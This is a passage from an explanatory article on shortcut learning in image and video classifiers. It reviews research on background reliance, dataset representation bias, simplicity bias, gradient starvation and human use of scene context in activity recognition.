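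Concept scores can still be informative if the tester checks them against a known shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 strengths, from 0% to 100%, and measured how much the classifier relied on it. As this reliance grew, the method's average score for the real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A tester who saw a similar fall could suspect that the classifier was using some other feature, but would need another method to identify it.

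### Swapping internal states

A more direct test is to change the network's internal states and see whether its answer changes. Wang and Lu do this layer by layer in *Inference Dynamics*. In its subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", "removed" means that the cue is present in the input image and the researchers remove it partway through the computation. The experiment doesn't show that a network retains information about a person who is absent from the image.

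The method needs a picture with the cue and a matched picture without it. It then works as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the same network and save the internal states after every layer.
2. At one layer of the run with the cue, replace the states at the cue's location with those from the run without it.
3. Let the network finish, and record the score, before softmax, of the label it originally chose. This score is called a logit.
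4. Repeat for every layer, starting each time from the unaltered runs.

Wang and Lu calculate two quantities at each layer. *Locality* measures whether the difference between the two runs is still concentrated where the cue was:

locality = difference at the cue's location / difference at all locations

The difference at a location is the distance between the two runs' lists of numbers there. *Withdrawability* measures how much of the cue's effect the swap undoes:

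withdrawability = (logit with cue − logit after swap) / (logit with cue − logit without cue)

Suppose the logit for "parasailing" is 6 with the canopy and 2 without it, so the canopy's total effect is 4. Some made-up results for three layers could be:

| Layer | Difference at canopy | Difference elsewhere | Locality | Logit after swap | Withdrawability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
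| Middle | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| Late | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.10 |

At the early layer, swapping the canopy's states lowers the logit by 3.8 of the possible 4, so withdrawability is 0.95. By the middle layer, most of the difference has spread to other locations, but the swap still works. At the late layer, it removes only a tenth of the effect, because the canopy has already changed the network's states at other locations. Wang and Lu call this *evidence lock-in* if withdrawability is 0.2 or less for at least three layers in a row.

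### How often the effect locks in

Their main datasets contain planted cues. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds are on a matching land or water background. UrbanCars has city and country cars, each usually with a matching background and a matching extra object. They also used Spawrious, which shows dog breeds in different environments, and ImageNet-9. In this table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last:

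| Dataset | Network | Locality falls first | Effect locks in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| Spawrious | ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 85.7% | 0.64 |
| Spawrious | ViT-B/16 | 81.6% | 88.9% | 0.60 |
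| ImageNet-9 | ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 83.8% | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-9 | ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 87.1% | 0.63 |

In 84% to 93% of cases, the cue's effect could no longer be removed at its original location after a certain point in the network, typically about three-fifths of the way through. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, reached this point slightly earlier, possibly because it can exchange information across the whole picture at every layer.

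These percentages exclude cues that the network hardly used. A pair was included only if the logit fell by at least 0.5, and only 51.4% of the otherwise suitable pairs on the two main datasets met this cut-off. "Removing" a background cue generally meant substituting another background, such as land for water, so the results describe the effect of changing the scene. Removing the scene entirely might have a different effect.

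The finding that locality falls first is weaker than it looks. Wang and Lu count locality as having fallen once it reaches half its initial value, but withdrawability only once it reaches 0.2. If the two curves fell in the same way, locality would still cross its threshold first.

Lock-in itself is more robust. The average lock-in rate on the main datasets was 78.6% at a withdrawability threshold of 0.1, 89.9% at 0.2 and 94.1% at 0.3. Swapping a wider area delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it, so the effect hadn't merely spread to neighbouring cells. Swapping random areas of the same size didn't produce the same pattern.

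The Waterbirds result for ResNet-50 is still surprising because the background usually covers most of the final grid of cells that the network averages. Replacing the background cells should undo much of the background's effect, unless the background acts mainly by changing the cells over the bird.

### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu also use these measurements to correct a network's answers. Their method, *Evidence Reset*, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small networks. The first takes the picture and a mask marking the cue, and either selects a layer or leaves the answer alone. The second fills in the states at the cue's location from the surrounding states, so the method needs no cue-free picture after training.

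During training, the target is the layer before lock-in with the highest value of

(1 − locality) × withdrawability

In the canopy example, the product is about 0.1 at the early layer and 0.48 at the middle one, so the middle layer would be the target. The product is larger at layers where the cue has begun to spread but a swap still works.

The researchers report worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the hardest combination of object and cue, such as waterbirds on land. Averaged over the two network designs, the results were:

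| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Cue removed from the picture | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Reset with the target layer supplied | 94.8% | 79.1% |

A reset inside the network works much better than removing the cue from the picture, which is odd. Wang and Lu argue that early removal also takes away context the network needs. But the reset network is trained to imitate the run on the cue-free picture, so it should do about as well as that run. Its training also uses the correct labels, which could give it an advantage, but leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points on average.

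Some pairs had no suitable layer for intervention. In 6.3% of pairs, the effect became impossible to remove before the first usable layer. In 6.8% it stayed removable throughout, and in 3.3% withdrawability fell below the threshold but didn't stay there. Where a suitable layer existed, Evidence Reset chose a layer more than two positions from the target in 7.5% of cases and wrongly did not intervene in 4.1%. In another 4.6% of these cases, it intervened but reduced the prediction's distance from the cue-free prediction by less than half.

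Correcting one cue can also strengthen another. In 11.8% of the UrbanCars cases where the researchers corrected only the background or only the extra object, the influence of the other cue rose noticeably.

Wang and Lu also tested whether erasing a cue from the internal states is enough to remove its effect on the predictions. They used LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear probe could use to read a property. Erasure reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the cue from 92.4% to 50.9%, where chance was 50%, but the predictions kept 28% of their original distance from the cue-free ones. Some of this distance may come from damage to other information, since the measure counts any departure from the cue-free prediction. Still, the sea may affect a classifier's answer even when a probe can't detect it.

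## Why training favours scenes and objects over the person

People film surfing at the sea and ironing next to an ironing board, so dataset makers who search the web for an activity by name mostly get clips of it in its usual setting. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018) note in *RESOUND* that "playing piano" is the only UCF101 class with pianos in it, so a classifier can identify it by detecting a piano. A classifier can likewise separate "basketball dunk" from "soccer juggling" by telling a basketball court from a football pitch.

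Collecting more clips in the same way doesn't help. In *REPAIR*, Li and Vasconcelos (2019) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own range of colours. When colour was most informative, a network trained on these digits did very well on new coloured ones but fell close to the 10% chance level on grey ones. Training on more digits coloured this way would only have strengthened its reliance on colour. They also found that randomly discarding clips from UCF101, Kinetics and HMDB51, another collection of short clips, hardly changed how well single frames predicted the labels.

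### Representation bias

*Representation bias* is the degree to which one kind of feature, such as the scene, is enough to solve a dataset. *RESOUND* defines it as

B(D, φ) = log( M(D, φ) / M_rnd )

Here D is the dataset, φ is the kind of feature, M(D, φ) is the best accuracy any algorithm can reach from that feature alone, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. The logarithm is natural. A score of 0 means the feature predicts no better than guessing.

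To measure it, Li and colleagues used three versions of ResNet-50, which they had trained to recognise objects, scenes and attributes of people. They kept these networks fixed and trained only a linear classifier on their outputs, one frame at a time. They averaged the classifier's scores over 25 frames of each test clip, so the classifier had no information about movement. The last column of the table converts the object score back into an accuracy by multiplying chance accuracy by e^B.

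| Dataset | Classes | Objects | Scenes | People | Accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 74% |
| Hollywood2 | 10 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 54% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 9% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 47% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 76% |
| Charades | 157 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 5% |
| ActivityNet | 200 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 20% |
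| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.31 | 23% |

Li and colleagues conclude that Kinetics is the most biased of these datasets. Kinetics has the highest score, but a dataset's maximum possible score is the logarithm of its number of classes, which is 1.8 for KTH and 6.0 for Kinetics. KTH and Diving48 have almost the same object score, although object features identify 74% of KTH clips and only 9% of Diving48 clips. The scores are easiest to compare between datasets with similar numbers of classes, such as Diving48 and HMDB51.

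*REPAIR* fixes this by measuring how much of the uncertainty about the label a feature removes:

bias = 1 − (lowest cross-entropy loss from the feature / entropy of the labels)

For 400 equally common classes, the entropy is 5.99. If the best scene-only classifier has an average loss of 3, the bias is about 0.5. The bias always lies between 0 and 1.

The *RESOUND* scores have two other weaknesses. First, bias is defined by the performance of the best possible algorithm, but Li and colleagues tried only one simple algorithm, so the true bias could be much higher. For example, the network that Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained on Kinetics with the people masked scored 63.9% on masked videos, which would make the bias about 5.5. Second, the three columns don't separate objects, scenes and people cleanly, because all three versions of ResNet-50 processed the whole frame. This may be why the three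 scores for each dataset are so close.

Bias also depends on which classes are included. For random sets of three ActivityNet classes, the scene score averaged 0.79. Li and colleagues then searched for the least biased set and lowered the score to 0.14. One set they found was hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting, which all happen in much the same rooms.

### Diving48

Li and colleagues built Diving48 on this principle, choosing classes that share their surroundings. It has 18,404 clips of 48 competitive dives. Every clip shows a board, a pool, spectators and a diver in swimwear, and no object in the background identifies the dive. The classes differ in the take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and the body's position in flight. Some pairs differ only in the number of somersaults. Online workers produced the labels by transcribing the information board that appears before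 each dive.

TSN, the simple video network from the background-only tests, reached 85.1% on UCF101 from three ordinary frames per clip. Using only ordinary frames, it reached 16.77% on Diving48. A 3D convolutional network's accuracy on Diving48 rose from 11.51% with 8 frames to about 21% with 32.

Diving48 may still have biases that nobody has measured. To avoid favouring particular competitions, Li and colleagues put clips from each one in both the training and the test set, whereas UCF101's makers recommended keeping related clips in the same set. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) argues that Diving48's split increases the risk of bias, because no test clip shows a dive at an unfamiliar site. It also reports that the best accuracy on Diving48 rose from 27% in 2018 to as much as 80%. Some of that rise could come from cues specific to each competition, though better video networks are the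 more obvious explanation.

### Skiing and surfing

Given data like these, how much should a good learner use the scene? Take a made-up dataset with two equally common classes, skiing and surfing. The scene agrees with the label in 95% of clips, since a few people ski on dry slopes or surf in indoor pools. The pose, as far as the camera lets anyone read it, agrees in 90%, because some riders are distant, blurred or half hidden. Suppose also that, within each class, an unusual scene makes an unreadable pose neither more nor less likely. The clips then divide as follows:

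| Scene suggests | Pose suggests | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | Right label | 85.5% |
| Right label | Wrong label | 9.5% |
| Wrong label | Right label | 4.5% |
| Wrong label | Wrong label | 0.5% |

With the person removed, a learner that uses the scene is right 95% of the time.

When the scene and pose conflict, the learner can compare their log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance that a cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

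scene: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

pose: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The difference is about 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68 that the scene is right. This matches the table, where the scene is right in 9.5 of the 14 percentage points of cases with a conflict.

An ideal learner would therefore give the scene's label in every conflict. Its accuracy would be 95% with or without the person, so its Background-Only Ratio would be 1. If a tester pasted a surfer onto a ski slope, it would answer "skiing" every time. This learner makes the best possible use of its training data, so these results don't show a defect in the network. The problem is in the data, because the scene matched the activity in 95% of the training clips and the tester's pasted videos break that link.

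Training would still reward the learner for reading the pose, even though doing so never changes its answer. Using both cues lowers the average cross-entropy loss from about 0.20 to 0.12, because the learner becomes more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they don't.

Steinmann and colleagues say one reason models learn shortcuts is that the relevant feature can be noisier than the spurious one. But the ideal learner's choice depends on how reliable each cue is. If the pose agreed with the label in 97% of clips, its log-odds would be 3.48, and the ideal learner would always follow the pose instead. To show that neural networks have a bias that reliability doesn't explain, an experiment would have to find a network that follows the less reliable cue or ignores one of two equally reliable cues.

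### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with this property. They count a feature as simpler if the boundary separating the classes needs fewer straight pieces. A linear feature needs one piece, because low values belong to one class and high values to the other. A "7-slab" feature needs six, because the classes alternate across seven bands of values.

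In one dataset, each example had 50 features, one linear and 49 5-slabs, and any one of them was enough to determine the label. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the features between examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slabs made no difference. The networks could still learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy when trained without the linear feature.

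In a harder case, the linear feature predicted the correct label for at most 95% of examples, while each 7-slab feature predicted it for all of them, so an ideal learner would get 100%. Six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. They scored 98% to nearly 100% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates and other training settings, but none helped.

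Four image networks, including ResNet-50, showed the same preference on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. They used only the digit, though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. This is weaker evidence, because the digit was also easier to classify without mistakes.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the linear feature in a simplified dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and rigorously defines simplicity bias for these networks.

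How far this applies to activities depends on whether scenes and objects are simpler than people. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple. That seems right for the sea, which a network can detect from a large patch of blue, whereas a surfer's stance depends on how several limbs are arranged. It is less clear that a clarinet or a toothbrush is simpler than the person holding it.

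In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in real pictures. They separated each picture into coarse components, such as gradual shading, and fine ones, such as the weave of a fabric. Networks trained on tissue samples, textiles, terrain and satellite images got most of their accuracy from a few coarse components. Removing those components from both the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% when the test pictures had artificial fog added.

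Removing information can't help an ideal learner, so the networks must have been making poor use of the fine detail. Simplicity bias is one explanation, but with limited training pictures, the coarse components may also have given the networks more to overfit. Removing those components raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of objects, but by 8% and 4% in two tests on photographs of everyday subjects in surroundings missing from the training set.

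### Gradient starvation

The arithmetic of cross-entropy suggests how a simple feature could stop a network from learning others. For each training example, the push to raise the correct label's score is

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability the network already gives that label. In the two-class example, p starts at about 0.5, so the push is 0.5. If the network quickly learns to recognise the sea and gives "surfing" a probability of 0.99, the push falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. The surfer's stance is still in the clip, but the network has almost no error left to correct by learning it. Only the few clips with an unusual scene still produce a strong push.

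*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect. In the paper's simplified case, one feature appears in every example of a class, another appears in only some, and the network learns the rarer one more slowly. Activity clips may often fit this pattern, with the sea visible in nearly every surfing clip but the surfer's stance visible in only some.

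In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proved for a simplified network that strengthening one feature can weaken the response to another. They also trained a small network on two curved, interlocking groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference.

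Their experiment with coloured digits is less convincing. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. But the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pictures, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was the more reliable cue in training, as the scene is in the skiing example. An ideal learner would have followed colour whenever the two cues conflicted and scored only 10% on the test, lower than the ordinary network.

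A test on photographs of celebrities is more informative because the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the hair is visible. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. ResNet-50 classified 94.61% of the test pictures correctly, but only 40.35% of those in the hardest group. The researchers added a penalty on extreme scores, which stops the network from becoming so confident that training no longer changes it. Accuracy on the hardest group rose to 83.24%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.64%. This fits their explanation, though they tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

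Pezeshki and colleagues say starvation isn't always harmful, since neglecting the weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant one still works on new data. They also discuss a chess book in which red arrows show the best moves. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but a network that has learned them can fit the training examples without learning chess.

### Predictive and available features

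Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that these experiments tend to mix. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it agrees with the label. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input, for example because it is large or has a strong signal.

Researchers made artificial data from two hidden features and varied how predictive and how available each one was. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature agreed with it no more often than that. They combined both features into an input of 100 numbers, scaling up the shortcut's part to make it more available. They then trained each network on 3,200 examples and compared its reliance on the shortcut with an ideal classifier's.

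When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with 64 times the core feature's strength and 85% predictivity biased the networks, and the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models had little bias, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it.

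Their mathematical analysis gives a simple rule for a two-layer network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

availability × μ

where μ rises with predictivity. It is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 2.33 for one that is right 99% of the time. A scene that is right in 90% of clips would therefore outweigh a pose that is right in 99%, as long as its signal was more than about 1.8 times as strong (2.33 / 1.28). The proof assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations, and it gives only the direction of the preference, not its size.

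Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. A background usually fills more of the frame than the person does, so this bias may matter a lot for activity recognition.

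They then used Waterbirds images in which the bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the land or water background agreed with it. An ideal classifier would follow the bird whenever the background was less reliable. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell sharply, and by much more than the ideal classifier's. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these pictures. This is good evidence that networks overuse backgrounds partly because backgrounds are big and colourful.

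More recently, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it was higher when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. By that measure at least, availability isn't independent of predictivity. However, the measure misses a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. In parasailing pictures, for example, it could detect the sea as a shortcut but miss the canopy.

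Training settings matter too. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a small white square to each training picture, in a different place for each class. Networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the square and much worse without it. Higher learning rates made them depend on it more. Convolutional networks were least affected and vision transformers most affected, but the paper is inconsistent about which transformers were worst. The abstract names those without positional encodings, which mark where each patch was in the picture, while the results and conclusion name those with them. The second version makes more sense, because only the square's position indicates the class. Even an ideal learner would use a square that always gives the answer, so the differences between networks are more informative than the reliance itself.

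### Why a perfect feature may not be enough

In the skiing example, the pose sometimes indicates the wrong activity. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network may still rely on the scene even when the pose is always right.

Their argument uses the *margin*, which measures how far an example is on the correct side of the boundary. If the two labels are +1 and −1, then

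margin = label × score

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss shrinks as the margins grow but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins. For a linear model whose training examples are separable, this leads towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

Puli and colleagues gave a linear model 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each:

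- one number always equalled the label, +1 or −1;
- one agreed with it in 90% of examples, but was ten times as large, +10 or −10;
- the other 298 were random noise.

To reach a margin of 1 from one feature alone, the model needs a weight of 1 on the perfect feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The solution keeps the sum of the squared weights small, so it favours the shortcut, which adds 0.01 to that sum, over the perfect feature, which adds 1. The shortcut gets 10% of the examples wrong, but the model can correct those by putting small weights on the noise, which in effect memorises them.

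The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but the noise it had memorised did not help on new examples. On a test set where the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of examples, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut worked and about 30% of those where it didn't.

This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have little bias. The likely explanation is that their artificial inputs contained only the two features, with no noise that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions. Photographs contain plenty of incidental detail, so Puli and colleagues' experiment is more realistic in this respect. But Puli and colleagues chose the factor of ten themselves, and their proof holds only if the shortcut is large enough and its exceptions are few enough.

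They also proved that a model which gives every training example the same margin must rely on the perfect feature alone, provided there are more training examples than numbers in each input. A shortcut makes the margin larger where it agrees with the label and smaller where it doesn't, so a model that uses one can't have equal margins. They designed losses that favour equal margins, and these reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks.

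The person seldom predicts the activity perfectly, because they may be out of frame or in a pose that fits several labels. An activity classifier probably favours the scene both because the scene is informative and because training exaggerates its advantage. None of these experiments used activity labels, so they don't show how much each reason contributes.

### Hospitals and crops

The same thing happens in tasks with no person or activity to recognise. Dalal and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks could identify the hospital that produced a chest X-ray with almost perfect accuracy. Pneumonia was more common at some of these hospitals than at others, so knowing the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis. If 30% of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and 2% of another's do, an ideal learner would also take the hospital into account whenever the lungs are hard to read.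 The network has not learned the pneumonia rate at a new hospital, and may apply the wrong one if the images resemble those from a hospital in its training data.

Dalal and colleagues also report that, in six of eight datasets of photographs of crops, networks classified patches that were mostly background at better than chance. Unequal class sizes explained only part of this, by allowing networks to beat chance by guessing the most common class. The most extreme result came from PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs, where a model trained on only eight background pixels reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance.

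By the *RESOUND* formula, those eight pixels have a score of ln(49 / 2.6) = 2.94. Diving48 has a similar number of classes, and its score for the object features of entire frames is half that. Eight background pixels can show the colour of the table and the light in the room, but not a leaf's shape or spots. The table and light were presumably similar for many leaves of one class because someone had photographed them in a single session.

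## Deciding whether a surviving cue is a shortcut or fair evidence

When a classifier still answers "skiing" after a tester has removed the skier, it is tempting to reason like this:

1. The label survives the removal.
2. The activity is no longer visible.
3. So the classifier used the wrong feature.
4. So it doesn't understand the activity.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez nearly make this argument when they write that a network trained on masked videos "has not really seen any action". But they base their claim of a "lack of true understanding" mainly on the mimed clips, which are better evidence for it than the masked videos.

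The label often stays the same after the person is removed, but its probability can still fall sharply. Suppose removing the skier lowers the probability of "skiing" from 99% to 40%, and the next most likely label has 15%. The classifier still answers "skiing", but it clearly relied on the skier. A tester who records only the labels will miss that reliance.

Whether the activity is still visible after the person is removed depends on the edit. Aglinskas and Anzellotti took more care than most to hide it. They combined the body's outlines from every frame of a video, enlarged the resulting area by a factor of 1.2 and inpainted that same area in every frame, so that no moving outline could reveal the pose. Human viewers still picked the right activity out of five options 76% of the time. If recognising an activity without seeing the person showed that a classifier doesn't understand activities,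 it would show the same about these viewers.

### The empty ski slope

When a classifier names an activity that is no longer visible, this shows that it used the wrong feature only if a better answer was available. For a classifier that must choose from 400 activities to label a picture of an empty ski slope, "skiing" is the best answer.

The tester keeps the original label, so "skiing" also counts as the correct answer in the test, and it is odd to then treat that answer as evidence of a fault. A classifier that gave "skiing" 90% probability would have a loss of 0.11 on this picture, compared with 5.99 for one that spread its probability evenly over the 400 labels.

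People also name activities for places when asked to. Müller Karoza's *Actions in Context* describes three experiments in which participants viewed scenes, named actions and identified the objects needed for them. Sparse scenes prompted simple actions such as opening a window, and richer scenes prompted activities that involve several objects. These answers don't show that the participants can't recognise cooking when they see it. A person can add that nobody is cooking at the moment, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't. This limitation comes from the list and would remain even if the classifier recognised skiers perfectly.

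### A sufficient cue may not be the one the model uses

Researchers who study language models have tested the same inference more directly. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this, but the people who wrote the examples left clues in it. For instance, they used the words "sleeping" and "cat" unusually often in false hypotheses. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on the hypotheses alone and another on both sentences. On a standard dataset, the first model answered 70% of the examples correctly and the second 91%.

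They then rewrote premises so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise from her walking an ox in a green field to her riding it through the Sahara. They picked examples that the hypothesis-only model or a crude word-counting model already answered correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues.

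The model trained on both sentences gave the new answer in about 73% of the 300 rewritten examples from this dataset. It did worst, at 42%, when the answer changed from "left open" to "true". So the model used the premise most of the time, although the clues probably still had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger call good scores on partial inputs "agnostic warning signs", meaning that the model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but the scores alone can't prove it.

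In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested whether models rely on only one part of their input, using ten datasets, two of which pair text with images. They replaced one part of the input with the corresponding part of another example, chosen at random, and counted how often the model dropped its original answer. How much models relied on one part alone depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, became less sensitive to the swap when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose.

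They swapped parts instead of deleting them because the gap left by a deletion may itself affect a model's output, as grey boxes may affect a video network's. A swap keeps both parts ordinary, at least in text. Action-Swap is the nearest equivalent for activities, but a pasted figure with rough edges is much less ordinary than a sentence from another example.

### What people use

If using the surroundings were a mistake, people would make it constantly. In *What’s she doing in the kitchen?* (2016), Wurm and Schubotz filmed 30 everyday actions, such as hammering or cracking an egg, in a fitting room, in a wrong one and against plain white. They pixelated the hands and objects, leaving only the coarse movements of the arms. In a separate check, people shown a still frame could name an object in only 5.9% of the actions. The results for 44 participants were:

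| Setting | Actions named correctly | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting room | 54% | 2,477 ms |
| Wrong room | 44% | 2,568 ms |
| Plain white | 43% | 2,444 ms |

The right room raised people's accuracy by about 10 points. The wrong room slowed them slightly but didn't lower their accuracy compared with a plain white background, so they seem to have used the room as evidence while still being able to overcome a misleading one. The response times are less reliable than the accuracies because they come from only 18% of trials.

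Context is most clearly fair evidence when the person is hard to see. In a photograph taken from across a valley, the skier may be a dozen dark pixels, and a viewer who ignored the snow would discard most of the information in the picture. Similarly, an ideal learner on the made-up skiing and surfing dataset relies on the scene whenever it is more reliable than the pose.

People also take in scenes and objects early. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) flashed 70 photographs at 30 people for between 33 and 500 milliseconds and asked them to write down everything they had seen. People could recognise objects and scenes after less than 90 milliseconds, but needed about 100 to recognise the specific action. They could therefore use the surroundings to narrow down the possible actions, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

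However, people don't treat all of these cues as equal to the body. In *Online prediction of others' actions*, Stapel, Hunnius and Bekkering (2012) had observers watch an actor take several steps and then say how the action would continue. Observers did best when the situation constrained the actor and the action was aimed at an object. But when the researchers moved or hid the object, the results suggested that the actor's movements played a crucial role. In Aglinskas and Anzellotti's experiment, people also did better with only the body than with only the background.

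The kind of object also matters. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cut 36 first-person kitchen videos into smaller and smaller crops, and tested over 3,000 people and a video network called Side4Video. People's accuracy fell sharply when the smallest crop they could still recognise was cut once more, which the researchers attribute to losing cues such as the contact between hand and object. The network's accuracy fell more gradually. The network depended more on objects in the surroundings than people did, and was sometimes more confident about a smaller crop.

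Human recognition falls sharply partly because the method places the last cut where people fail. The difference in cues is more informative. A knife in someone's hand and a kettle on the counter are both "objects" in a background-only test, but people seem to depend much more on the knife.

### Recognising an activity from motion alone

The last step of the argument, that the classifier doesn't understand the activity, needs some test of what it can do without the surroundings. The Appearance Free Dataset, which *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* introduced, removes everything except motion. The researchers made it from UCF101 in three steps:

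1. Fill one frame with randomly coloured pixels.
2. Use a program called RAFT to estimate how each part of the original video moves from one frame to the next.
3. Move the random pixels in the same way, frame by frame.

Any single frame of the result is noise, but the movement appears when the video plays. To check this, the researchers trained an image network on single frames. It scored 65.6% on ordinary UCF101 frames and 1.1% on the noise frames, which is about chance. It scored 29.4% on pictures of the motion estimates, because these show the outlines of whatever is moving.

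Ten volunteers then watched 90 ordinary videos and 90 noise videos of five exercises that are hard to tell apart from one frame: lunges, push-ups, pull-ups, jumping jacks and "swing". The researchers tested video networks on the same five classes. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, where chance is 20%:

| | Ordinary video | Noise video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 89.8 |
| X3D M | 98.8 | 71.5 |
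| SlowFast | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| I3D | 95.6 | 55.1 |
| MViT | 95.1 | 22.2 |
| E2S-X3D | 99.4 | 90.8 |

X3D M matches people on ordinary videos but is 18 points behind them on motion alone. MViT, a vision transformer for video, drops almost to chance. People had only four practice videos per exercise in the noise format, although they could replay each test video as often as they liked.

This table measures how well each network can learn from motion alone, so it doesn't prove that the networks use shortcuts on ordinary videos. The researchers trained each network on noise videos before testing it on them. The low scores can't come from unfamiliar input, or from reliance on the scene, because the videos had no scene. Most of these designs were poor at extracting motion, even when they had nothing else to learn from. A network like that will rely on appearance in ordinary videos partly because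 it can't extract much from motion.

Not all neural networks have this limitation. E2S-X3D, which the researchers designed with one stream for ordinary frames and another for RAFT's motion estimates, did as well as people. The researchers also used RAFT to make the noise videos, which may have given E2S-X3D an advantage, but an older two-stream network that also used RAFT scored only 62.3%.

Asking whether X3D M "understands" push-ups is less useful than asking which ability it lacks and whether anyone needs that ability. X3D M can't recognise some exercises from motion alone.

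### The case for calling it a fault

There are still at least three good reasons to object to a classifier that relies on the background, but each needs evidence beyond the fact that the label stays the same after the person is removed.

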